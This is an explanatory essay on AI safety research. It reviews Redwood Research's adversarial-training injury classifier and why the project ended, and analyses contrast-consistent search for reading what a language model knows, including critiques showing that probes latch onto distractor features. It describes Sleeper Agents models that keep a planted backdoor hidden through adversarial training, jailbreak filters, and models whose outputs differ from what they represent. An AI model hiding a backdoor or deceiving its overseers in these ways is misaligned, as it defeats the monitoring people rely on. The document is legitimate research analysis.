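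This is more an argument that success would have taught Redwood the wrong thing than an explanation of the failure. If a larger model had solved the injury task by reading better, that would have shown little about whether training can stop a capable model from misbehaving on purpose. The argument is strongest for a model that acts. It is weaker for a filter that watches another model, because a filter that doesn't understand what it sees can let a very capable model cause a catastrophe.

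| Explanation | A direct test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Examples too mild | Reward contractors for severe injuries, retrain, and search for severe failures again | Redwood took the question to simpler tasks |
| Too little retraining | Collect attacks in many small batches and retrain after each | Redwood took the question to simpler tasks |
| Model too small | Train a larger classifier on the same examples and attack it afresh | Redwood measured the poor fit; a reader tried one passage on GPT-3 |
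| Task allows failure through incompetence | Narrow the definition and train the generator | Redwood judged that this would mean starting again |

All four explanations were testable, but Redwood ended the injury project without running any of these tests on it. Its view that the result was not negative is therefore reasonable but unproven. The project showed that this method, with a model of this size, falls far short of high-stakes reliability, but not which component was at fault.

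### The move to simpler tasks

In a comment on the September post, a reader, Rubi Hudson, asked why the project was over if the team had so many ideas about what went wrong. Ziegler, posting as dmz, answered that the team could learn faster in simpler settings for the time being. He added that redefining the task and training the generator would have meant "basically" starting from scratch anyway.

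The new work was already under way in August, so the September post did not prompt it. In the new tasks, a short program could check whether an output counted as catastrophic, so the team could quickly try many kinds of attack and training instead of waiting days for contractors to write and label passages. It wanted to know which search methods find failures in language models, whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, and how often a model needs retraining. Redwood's interpretability team also examined some of the small models and had very early results suggesting new attacks.

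Ziegler had described a drawback of these faster tasks to Filan. Real catastrophes are hard to define, and only people can recognise many of them. A researcher with an automatic checker may come to rely on calling it millions of times, which nobody could do with human judges. Researchers could therefore use the simple tasks to learn how adversarial training behaves under good conditions, but they would have had to test any success again with human judgment.

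Redwood never ran that further test. Jacob Steinhardt, who advised the follow-up work and recommends that researchers take the steps with the highest failure rates first, later wrote that the team tried a number of simpler settings and dropped the direction after several months with less progress than it wanted. He thought it could have made that decision after one or two months. Some of the delay came from not knowing the existing research well enough, and the team once spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem in the field.

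By March 2023, outside critics of Redwood understood that it had largely dropped adversarial training. Its website then listed six research projects, and the injury classifier was the only one on adversarial training. The list did not include the work on simple tasks. So adversarial training stopped being one of Redwood's main lines of research sometime in the six months after the September post. The public knows least about the experiments that came just before the decision. Ziegler later joined Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team.

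According to Shlegeris, Redwood split its research between adversarial training and its other main line, interpretability, in late 2021 because it thought the injury project "had gone pretty well", not because the classifier had failed. He now considers that judgment premature.

### Whether the project should have been shorter

In Redwood Research's podcast, Shlegeris said that the project had gone surprisingly badly and had little influence. Around six people worked on it at first, then more, and after six months the team shrank to four. He thinks Redwood should have assumed that its first machine learning paper would be poor and started with a one-month project, so that bad choices would waste little time. He would also have published sooner and set a lower bar for success.

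A month would probably have been enough to train a baseline classifier, let people attack it, retrain it once and see how much slower they became. It would not have been enough to label 100,000 test passages, and retraining only once would have strengthened the complaint that the team retrained too little. But the team would have learned early that contractors drift towards borderline injuries and that the definition of injury was too broad. Both problems were easy to fix at the start and became much harder to fix once tens of thousands of labels depended on them. Ziegler told Filan that the team had similarly noticed the accidental surplus of Alex Rider stories but left it alone because the existing data came from that generator.

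Steinhardt objected to a different part of the design, which was that the project took on two ambitious goals at once. It tried to defend against attacks of any form, and it relied on a definition of failure that only people could apply. Redwood cared mainly about the first goal, and Steinhardt thought it should have started with the simplest version of that problem. This fits Shlegeris's view, since an automatic checker would also have made a one-month project feasible. The simple tasks of autumn 2022 were in effect the project both men wished had come first.

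In a later review of the September post, Habryka called the project reasonable and praised the team for admitting that it had overstated its results. He thought Redwood had not made similar errors since.

### Later evidence on adversarial training

Ziegler suspected that a model might learn to recognise attacks instead of becoming safe, and *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, described a similar problem in January 2024. The researchers deliberately trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They then searched for other prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the models not to misbehave on those. The models could respond by becoming better at recognising the real trigger, so they looked safe under attack but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, the experiment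 doesn't measure how often it would arise on its own. It does show that surviving the attacks used in training is weak evidence of safety against an attack that nobody has found.

Redwood had seen a version of this problem in 2022. A model might misbehave only when it sees a genuine record of Bitcoin transactions long enough to prove that the year is 2030. An attacker couldn't write such a record even if they knew it was the trigger. Redwood hoped that relaxed adversarial training would help by letting the attacker describe or imitate a situation without constructing the actual input. Other researchers have since developed one form of this idea, latent adversarial training, in which the attacker alters the model's activations directly and the model learns to behave well despite the changes. The attacker no longer has to write the triggering text, but still has to find changes that resemble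 those the real trigger would cause.

The closest later counterpart to the injury filter is a commercial product, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025. These are filters around a chatbot, trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They protect against jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to give harmful information despite its safeguards, especially about weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation, which judges each response together with the conversation that led to it, much as Redwood's classifier read the prompt along with the continuation. The earlier filters examined the chatbot's output in isolation, so they could miss harm that was only apparent from the conversation.

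*Constitutional Classifiers++* gets most of its compute savings by screening all traffic with a lightweight classifier and passing only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. Suppose the first check uses 1% as much compute as the second and passes on 1.5% of exchanges (invented numbers). The average compute per exchange is then 2.5% of what it would be if the second check ran every time, a fortyfold reduction. The system also uses linear probes, which need little extra compute because they read activations that the chatbot has already computed.

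Cunningham and colleagues report that the complete system uses a fortieth as much computation as their baseline classifier for whole exchanges, and has a refusal rate of 0.05% in real use. They cite 1,700 hours of testing by people trying to break it as evidence that it is robust. Redwood's final classifier rejected 24.5% of harmless passages, about 500 times that refusal rate. The two figures come from very different traffic, and most chatbot users never ask about anything close to a forbidden subject. Even so, a chatbot's filter has to tell harmful text from harmless text much more accurately than Redwood's did. Redwood could use a strict threshold because rejected sentences were easy to replace, but a chatbot that refuses a quarter of reasonable questions is useless.

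These classifiers have a weaker goal than Redwood's, which was to have no failures at all. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get past the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. Stopping those makes misuse much harder even if a single question sometimes gets through. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Redwood's contractors could also see the classifier's score and rewrite the continuation word by word, and Shlegeris noted that real attackers don't get such tools. A filter against human misuse also doesn't show what would happen if the model itself were looking for a way past it.

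The later systems show that trained filters, improved through repeated attacks, can be accurate and cheap enough for everyday use, but not that they can prevent every catastrophe. Ethan Perez, who worked on these systems, told Shlegeris that Redwood's injury paper had not influenced them much. Shlegeris thinks the main difference is that Redwood chose an artificial definition of failure and had a model continue stories, whereas Anthropic's team defended a chatbot against a real danger. In the conversation where Shlegeris described this, Greenblatt said that Redwood should perhaps have made some version of Constitutional Classifiers itself in 2022 or 2023.

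### Whether the result justified stopping

Redwood's critics argued in 2023 that the failure was entirely predictable. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers against small changes to pictures, and the best defended classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, still classified fewer than half of the attacked images correctly. Redwood had allowed changes of any size. Steinhardt replied that after any ambitious project fails, people can argue that the failure was predictable, and that he blamed the execution rather than the choice of problem.

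If the critics were right that the project would probably fail, they could fairly criticize how Redwood spent its time, but the failure was then only weak evidence against adversarial training. For example, a researcher might have thought adversarial training had a 40% chance of being workable, and that a first attempt like Redwood's would fail 90% of the time if it was and 95% of the time if it wasn't. After the failure, that researcher's estimate would fall only to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.57), or about 39%.

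Given the problems Ziegler listed, poor execution could easily explain a failure of this kind. Continuing would have taken a lot of work. By Shlegeris's figures, the project had already used at least four person-years by the May announcement, not counting the contractors, and fixing the task meant collecting most of the data again. The simple tasks could answer several of the same questions faster. These are good reasons to end the injury project, and they don't depend on adversarial training being a bad idea.

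The later decision to give up adversarial training is harder to judge. It followed several months of disappointing work in settings that Redwood had chosen because they were easier, and failure there is stronger evidence against the method than failure on the injury task. Steinhardt's account suggests that inexperience slowed this work too, but without published results, outsiders can't tell how much. Redwood could also turn to interpretability, which by then had its own team, so stopping may well have been a sensible use of a small staff. The published classifier result had ended only one project, and it left the team hopeful enough to try adversarial training again.

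## How contrast-consistent search looks for what a model knows

Redwood's injury classifier learned from people who could say whether a sentence described an injury, but contrast-consistent search (CCS) is for questions where nobody can supply the right answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to answer yes-no questions from a language model's activations alone, without using labelled examples or the model's own answers. They distrusted those answers because training can reward a model for sounding right to people, as in the diamond example, or for repeating mistakes in human-written text.

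### Building the pairs

CCS starts by writing out each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of these texts is true and the other false, and CCS doesn't need labels showing which is which. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, so a pair about a film review can end in "positive" and "negative".

The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token, usually in the final layer. The two sets of activations differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. The first difference is easy to find but doesn't show which text is true. A probe that detected only the final word could give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0. Those probabilities would add up to 1 for every question,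 as CCS requires, but the probe would answer "yes" to everything.

To remove this difference, the researchers normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately. They replace each activation φ from a "Yes" text with (φ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that activation over all the "Yes" texts. They do the same for the "No" texts, using the average and standard deviation over those texts.

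Suppose one activation is 6 for true texts and 4 for false texts when they end in "Yes", and −4 for true texts and −6 for false texts when they end in "No". If half the questions have the answer "yes", the average is 5 for the "Yes" texts and −5 for the "No" texts. Subtracting each group's average from its own texts leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one, whichever word it ends in. A single average over all the texts would be zero, so subtracting it would change nothing. Burns and colleagues report that CCS doesn't work at all without subtracting the separate averages, while dividing by the spread matters less.

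Normalising removes only the average effect of the final word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this step as removing the most prominent difference within the pairs, and notes that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

### Training a probe without labels

CCS uses a linear probe that squeezes its weighted sum of the normalised activations into a number between 0 and 1. For each question it produces p(yes), the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p(no), the probability that the "No" text is true. Ordinary training would compare these with the right answer. CCS compares them with each other, using a loss with two parts:

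- **Consistency:** (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))²
- **Confidence:** min(p(yes), p(no))²

Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of the two as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs.

If the probe gives a pair p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2, the two add up to 1.1 instead of 1, and the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller value, 0.2² = 0.04. The probability that the answer is "yes" is 0.9 when estimated from the "Yes" text and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 when estimated from the "No" text. CCS averages these estimates to 0.85 and answers "yes" because the average is above 0.5.

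| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the consistency loss alone, the probe could output 0.5 for every text, which is perfectly consistent but carries no information. If it were trained only on the confidence loss, it could output 0 for every text, calling both answers false. Together, the two losses push one probability towards 1 and the other towards 0.

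The confidence loss depends only on the smaller number, so it slightly favours lower probabilities. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 also average to an answer of 0.85, but their total loss is 0.02 instead of 0.05. The Google DeepMind critique, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, calls this downward bias unmotivated and uses a symmetrical version of the loss. The formula treats both halves of the pair alike, so the bias doesn't favour "yes" over "no".

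Burns and colleagues trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the version with the lowest loss, a choice that also needs no labels. Training is fast because the language model doesn't change.

### Why the sign is undetermined

The first two rows of the table have the same loss but opposite answers, so a probe that gives high probabilities to false texts can do as well as one that gives them to true texts. Training therefore sorts the questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "yes".

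Burns and colleagues scored the probe's test answers both as given and all reversed, and reported the higher accuracy. Choosing between the two takes one bit of information from the labels. This adds little to a score obtained by chance, since someone flipping a coin for 400 test questions would average about 52% instead of 50%. But a probe that gets 70% of its answers wrong is reported as 70% accurate, while a model that answers the same questions directly with the same error rate scores 30%.

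They also described a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one should be true and the other false. A compound statement saying that both are true must then be false, so the group the probe assigns it to is the false one. This method works only if the model can handle compound statements, and the reported accuracies don't depend on the method.

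### How accurate it was

The experiments covered six language models and ten data sets, including film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, reading comprehension and physical common sense. Burns and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each data set (500 from the smallest), balanced so that each answer was right half the time. They trained on 60% of the examples and tested on the rest. On average, they used nine wordings of the question for each data set.

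They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, in which the model is asked the question without worked examples and the answer it gives the higher probability is taken. Some models lean towards one answer whatever the question, so they also tested a calibrated version, which shifts the cut-off until each answer comes up half the time. As an upper limit, they trained an ordinary probe on the correct labels.

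| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.0% |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average of these five | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 87.9% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.7% |

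The averages leave out T0, which had already trained on nine of the ten data sets, including some of the test questions.

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot prompting by an average of four points of accuracy, which is the paper's headline result. Much of that comes from T5, where the gain was almost 13 points. The average gain on the other four models was less than two points, and CCS did worse on RoBERTa. CCS's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the question, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, about half that of calibrated prompting.

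The probe trained with labels did far better than either CCS or calibrated prompting. CCS closed only about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and that probe, so the activations contained a lot of information about the right answers that CCS missed. Some of the gap may instead be because labelled examples also provide information about what counts as a right answer in a particular task.

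In *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*, a Stanford student project, Byun and Baker ran CCS on RoBERTa with two sets of reviews, and it beat the model's own answers by 4 to 10 points. The gap between p(yes) and p(no) was also a useful sign of reliability. By keeping only answers with a large gap, they could accept 29% of the answers about film reviews at 99% accuracy, against 8% for the best filter that used only the model's outputs. Reviews seem to suit the method, since RoBERTa is the model on which CCS lost to calibrated prompting across all ten data sets.

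### Whether the probe only reads off the model's answer

High accuracy alone can't show that CCS finds anything beyond the answer the model would output. Burns and colleagues tried to separate what CCS finds from what the model outputs by making the model's answers worse. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, including that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates the preceding text should then answer the real question badly, even if it represents the right answer internally.

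With the misleading prefix, UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the closest the experiments came to the situation CCS was designed for, in which a model's output differs from what it represents internally. But the prefix substantially reduced accuracy only for UnifiedQA, one of the six models tested, and GPT-J became slightly more accurate.

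It is also unclear why UnifiedQA got worse. Burns and colleagues say that a prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the strangeness of the prefix may have caused the drop. They found that after the prefix with absurd answers, UnifiedQA gave high probability to many irrelevant words, including numbers, which several of those answers had contained. They take this as some evidence that the model was imitating the prefix. But it could have been copying the form of those answers without copying their falsehood, and a model distracted by its prompt is a poor substitute for one that gives a false answer while representing the true one.

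The result also depended on which activations the probe was trained on. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the text, and a decoder, which generates the answer. The probe's accuracy was stable with the encoder's activations, but with the decoder's, the prefix cut it from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for the model's own answers. Burns and colleagues conclude that activations further from the output are less tied to the model's eventual answer. On T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS also worked better in the middle layers than at the end.

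A separate test used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. The researchers put the proposed answer in the middle of the text and took the activations from the end, where the model's output should reveal little about that answer. On product reviews, CCS was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the model's outputs at the same position. This is stronger evidence that CCS can recover something the output doesn't show than the test with the misleading prefix, though it comes from one model and one easy task.

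Burns and colleagues also trained probes on one data set and tested them on the others, to check whether each probe had learned a quirk of its own data. Probes trained on the Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the data sets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same data set, so what they detect isn't specific to reviews.

### What the consistency rule added

The researchers also tried two methods that use contrast pairs without the CCS loss. Both subtract the normalised activations of one half of each pair from those of the other, then look for a natural division in the differences. One takes the direction in which the differences vary most and splits the questions at zero, and it averaged 70.1% accuracy. The other looks for a direction along which the differences form two separate clumps, and it averaged 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

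Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a prominent feature and easy to find once the pairs exist. In some cases, CCS did well after training on a single pair. From the same numbers, the consistency rule appears to add only about one point. If CCS succeeds mainly because of the pairs, its success is weak evidence that the rule picks out truth.

### Why truth might be easy to single out

That argument has two steps. The first is that a language model can predict text better if it represents whether the text so far is true, because a passage full of true statements will probably continue with more of them. Models often represent useful features as directions that a linear probe can find.

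The second step is that truth follows rules of logic that, according to Burns and colleagues, few other features in a model are likely to follow. A probe for truth has to change its output when "Yes" becomes "No". A probe for animals would give both texts in the pair about cats a probability near 1, because both mention an animal, and its loss would be close to 2, the worst possible.

Other features can also reverse between the two texts, such as what a typical person would say about cats. Burns accepted this but expected a model to represent only a few such features consistently. It might help a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it, but tracking whether Bill Gates would believe it is rarely useful unless the text is about him. Researchers could then list all the candidates and work out which one was the model's own view. Burns imagined between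 two and eight candidates and thought even a thousand would be manageable.

He also suggested choosing between them by using hard questions on which people have no opinion. A feature for human opinion should stay near 50% on these questions, while a feature for what a more capable model believes should be close to 0% or 100%.

*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* disputes the number of candidates. People with different politics, cultures and superstitions write the text on the internet, and representing what each group believes would likely help a model predict it. The disagreement is partly about whether a model represents all those viewpoints on every question or only when they are relevant to the text. The critics also proved that the CCS loss doesn't distinguish knowledge from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions.

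### From current models to superhuman ones

Burns and colleagues claimed that CCS can answer questions with fairly high accuracy from unlabelled activations, and called this an initial step towards finding out what models know rather than what they say. They acknowledged that the method requires a model that can judge whether a text is true and does so while reading it. They had not tested CCS on a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

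The greater hope was that a method like this could reveal what a superhuman model knows. Burns said the results didn't show this, or that CCS could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a person would say. He still put the probability at 75–80% that future models would represent truth in a similarly simple way, even on questions no person can answer, or that developers could easily modify them to do so. Most of his confidence rested on the second possibility. He also thought researchers had neglected methods that don't use human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a later paper by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, introduced another such method.

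Burns argued for extrapolating from current models on the grounds that CCS never uses human answers in training, so the procedure stays the same when questions become too hard for people. Success on questions that people can check should therefore be some evidence about the ones they can't. But people already knew the answer to every test question. On such questions, a probe for truth and a probe for what a well-informed person would say give nearly the same answers, with nearly the same accuracy. Burns himself guessed that current models might represent only what a well-informed person would say.

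## Why contrast-consistent search can find something other than knowledge

Within a year of its publication, several researchers had rerun CCS, tried it on other models and sentences, and compared it with simpler methods. They mostly agreed that a model's activations contain information about truth, but they doubted that the consistency rule was responsible for finding it, or that a probe had found truth just because it satisfied the rule. In December 2023, a team at Google DeepMind supported these doubts with experiments and a proof about the CCS loss.

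### Many probes work about as well

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, retested CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only the data sets where a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. In CCS's favour, a single probe trained on all these data sets together did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS had not simply found a different quirk in each one.

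Roger also tried untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier data sets, partly because the scoring doesn't let any probe fall below 50%. Burns replied in the comments that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors. Training does help, then, but on an easy data set, a score of 80% is a much smaller improvement over a random probe than over a coin flip.

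Next, Roger trained 20 CCS probes one after another, requiring each probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, the first was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and average accuracy fell only slightly over the series. He concluded that there are at least 20 candidates for what the model represents as true, and that choosing among them might be hard.

Burns wasn't convinced, because 20 directions need not be 20 different features. Suppose every true text has the activations (1, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1). A probe that reads the first number and a probe that reads the second have directions at right angles, but they always give the same answers. Roger measured how accurate his probes were, not how often they agreed, so his experiment doesn't show whether they found different features. Accuracy does limit disagreement, since two probes that are wrong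 on 8% and 9% of questions can disagree on at most 17%. But people knew the answers to all the questions in his experiment, and probes that agree on those could still disagree on questions nobody can check.

Roger also removed the direction from the average false text to the average true one. New probes then did no better than chance, which Burns took as a sign that the model has only one truth-like feature. But another commenter showed that the same thing can happen with artificial data containing two separate features that each predict the answer, so the result is weak evidence for a single feature.

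The trained probes did not always satisfy the consistency rule on new questions either. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a loss of 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.2, and Roger's trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than that outside their training data. They often rated both answers to a question as true, or both as false, and still chose correctly because they gave the correct answer a higher score. Burns thought this mattered less than accuracy, since a method that needs no labels can always include the new questions in its training data.

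### What the consistency rule contributes

In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and little from its loss. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* cites his observation that principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the pairs' differences vary most, is 97–98% as effective as CCS.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical reason for this in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Take any direction, and let X and Y be the positions along it of the "Yes" and "No" texts after normalisation. Both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

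Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term makes the variance larger when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore favours roughly what the CCS loss favours, without any reference to logic or probability. Both methods tend to find whichever feature makes the largest difference between the two halves, and that feature may or may not be truth.

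The exact form of the loss also seems to matter little. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues) introduced a different loss with an adjustable setting. One value gives almost the same probe as CCS, and another appears to give higher accuracy.

CCS also depends on how often each answer is right. Burns and colleagues balanced their data so that each was right half the time, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that the method can fail without this balance. The earlier normalisation example, where true texts ended up at 1 and false ones at −1, suggests one reason. If 90% of the correct answers had been "yes", the averages would have been 5.8 and −5.8. For nine questions in ten, the true text would then end up at 0.2 and the false one at −0.2, a gap that noise could easily hide.

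### Trouble with other models and sentences

In the original experiments, CCS was only about 62% accurate on GPT-J, the only one of the six models that was autoregressive, meaning that it reads text from left to right and predicts the next token, as GPT and most later chatbots do. Roger found that adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" after the answer made CCS much worse on GPT-J's last layer, although a probe trained with labels still worked. CCS was more stable when it used activations from eight layers earlier. He tentatively suggested that the last layer keeps only what helps to predict the next token. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang replicated a way of improving CCS on autoregressive models, so this weakness was at least partly fixable.

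Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on LLaMA 30b, an autoregressive model from Meta, using pairs much closer to the simple idea behind the method. Each pair was a statement and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%.

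| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

About half the statements of each kind were true, so a probe for truth should have averaged about 0.5 on both. In two of the layers, the probes had instead learned to detect the word "not", which normalisation is supposed to prevent. However, the probes in the table were nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 100 units, and such probes can separate two groups even when the groups' averages are the same. Levinstein and Herrmann say that the other versions they tried gave similar results, and they accept that a better normalisation may exist.

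They didn't expect a better normalisation to solve the underlying problem. For any statement *x* and any property *P*, the probability that "*x* is true and has *P*" and the probability that "*x* is false or lacks *P*" must add up to one. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be perfectly consistent. They also pointed out that a CCS probe's outputs are not degrees of belief. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, but outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 reduce it to 0.0001, however unsure the model is.

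Using labels did not easily solve the problem. On the same model, probes trained with labels on ordinary statements were right about 81–83% of scientific facts but only 37–41% of negated ones. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind generalized the argument against the loss in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. The earlier probe for animals had a high loss because it treated both halves of a pair alike. But a different probe could give a high probability to a "Yes" text if it mentions an animal, and to a "No" text if it doesn't. This probe would be no better at identifying true answers, but it would have the lowest possible loss.

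**Theorem 1.** Let *h* be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question *q*. The probe with p(yes) = h(q) and p(no) = 1 − h(q) has zero loss, and its averaged answer is h(q).

The proof only requires putting these values into the loss. The consistency loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*, and one of those is always 0. The averaged answer is (h + 1 − (1 − h))/2 = h. In this example, *h* is 1 if the question mentions an animal:

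| Question | Right answer | p(yes) = h | p(no) = 1 − h | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is ice colder than steam? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Do spiders have six legs? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A probe can answer two of four yes-no questions correctly and two incorrectly, and still have zero loss on all four. There are 16 ways to answer four yes-no questions, and each has a probe with zero loss. Only the set of right answers and its exact reverse are useful for finding the truth. For 1,000 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers with zero loss.

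A real CCS probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so its loss is never zero. Farquhar and colleagues cover this case with a second theorem, which uses the symmetrical version of the loss.

**Theorem 2.** Let *p* be any probe, f(q) its answer to each question *q*, and g(q) any other set of answers. Define a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a, and let p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)] for either text *x* in the pair for *q*. Then the probe p′ has the same loss as *p* and gives the answers g(q).

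The expression in square brackets is 0 when *f* and *g* agree about a question and 1 when they differ. Combining a probability *p* with 0 leaves it unchanged, and combining it with 1 gives 1 − *p*. So the new probe keeps the old probabilities where *f* and *g* agree and reverses them where they differ.

For example, reversing p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The consistency loss is 0.01 either way. The symmetrical confidence loss squares the smallest of p(yes), p(no), 1 − p(yes) and 1 − p(no), so it is also 0.1² = 0.01 either way. The original confidence loss, with its downward bias, would fall from 0.04 to 0.01.

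### Why a proof was not enough

The theorems show that a low loss alone can't distinguish knowledge from any other way of dividing up the questions, but they don't show that CCS will find the wrong division in practice. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the model's activations. With thousands of activations and a few hundred questions, such a sum can fit many arbitrary patterns in the training data, but it can work on new questions only if it fits a pattern that the model represents. The pattern the probe learns depends on the model, the prompt, the training procedure and the random starting point. If truth were usually the most prominent pattern, CCS could work well despite the theorems.

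It is also puzzling how a linear probe could learn an irrelevant feature. Suppose both texts in each pair end in the same word, which is "banana" for half the pairs and "shed" for the rest. A probe for "banana" gives both texts in a pair the same probability, so it has a high loss. To get a low loss, it has to reverse its output between "Yes" and "No", but normalisation removes the average difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts.

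Laurito and colleagues explain that the model may represent the *combination* of the two words along a direction of its own. Suppose one activation has these values:

| | "Yes" text | "No" text |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in "banana" | 1 | −1 |
| Ends in "shed" | −1 | 1 |

This activation averages zero over the "Yes" texts and zero over the "No" texts, so subtracting those averages changes nothing. A linear probe can read it, satisfy the consistency rule, and sort the questions by whether they contain "banana" or "shed". Truth also combines something about the question with the answer at the end. In a film review task, for example, a text is true if its final word matches the review. Normalisation leaves both combinations in place, and the loss is equally low for both.

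### Random words and stated opinions

To find out which features CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: T5-11B, which was used in the original CCS experiments; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, a larger autoregressive model. The main data sets covered film reviews, yes-no questions about a passage, and topic classification. They compared CCS with PCA, k-means (which sorts the pairs' differences into two clusters), untrained random probes, and a probe trained on labels. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the CCS probe with the lowest loss.

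In the first experiment, they added "Banana" after the answer in half the film reviews and "Shed" in the other half. The methods that don't use labels had classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy on Chinchilla fell to 50% when the extra words were added. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and many CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. Laurito and colleagues found much the same with Mistral-7B and other pairs of random words. In their test, CCS fell to 53% and PCA to 51%, while a probe trained with labels still reached 94%, so the information about the reviews was still present.

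The second experiment used an opinion as the distraction. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. It then asked what the reader thought and ended with one of the two answers. In every layer of Chinchilla that the team tested, CCS, PCA and k-means predicted Alice's opinion, mostly regardless of the review's sentiment.

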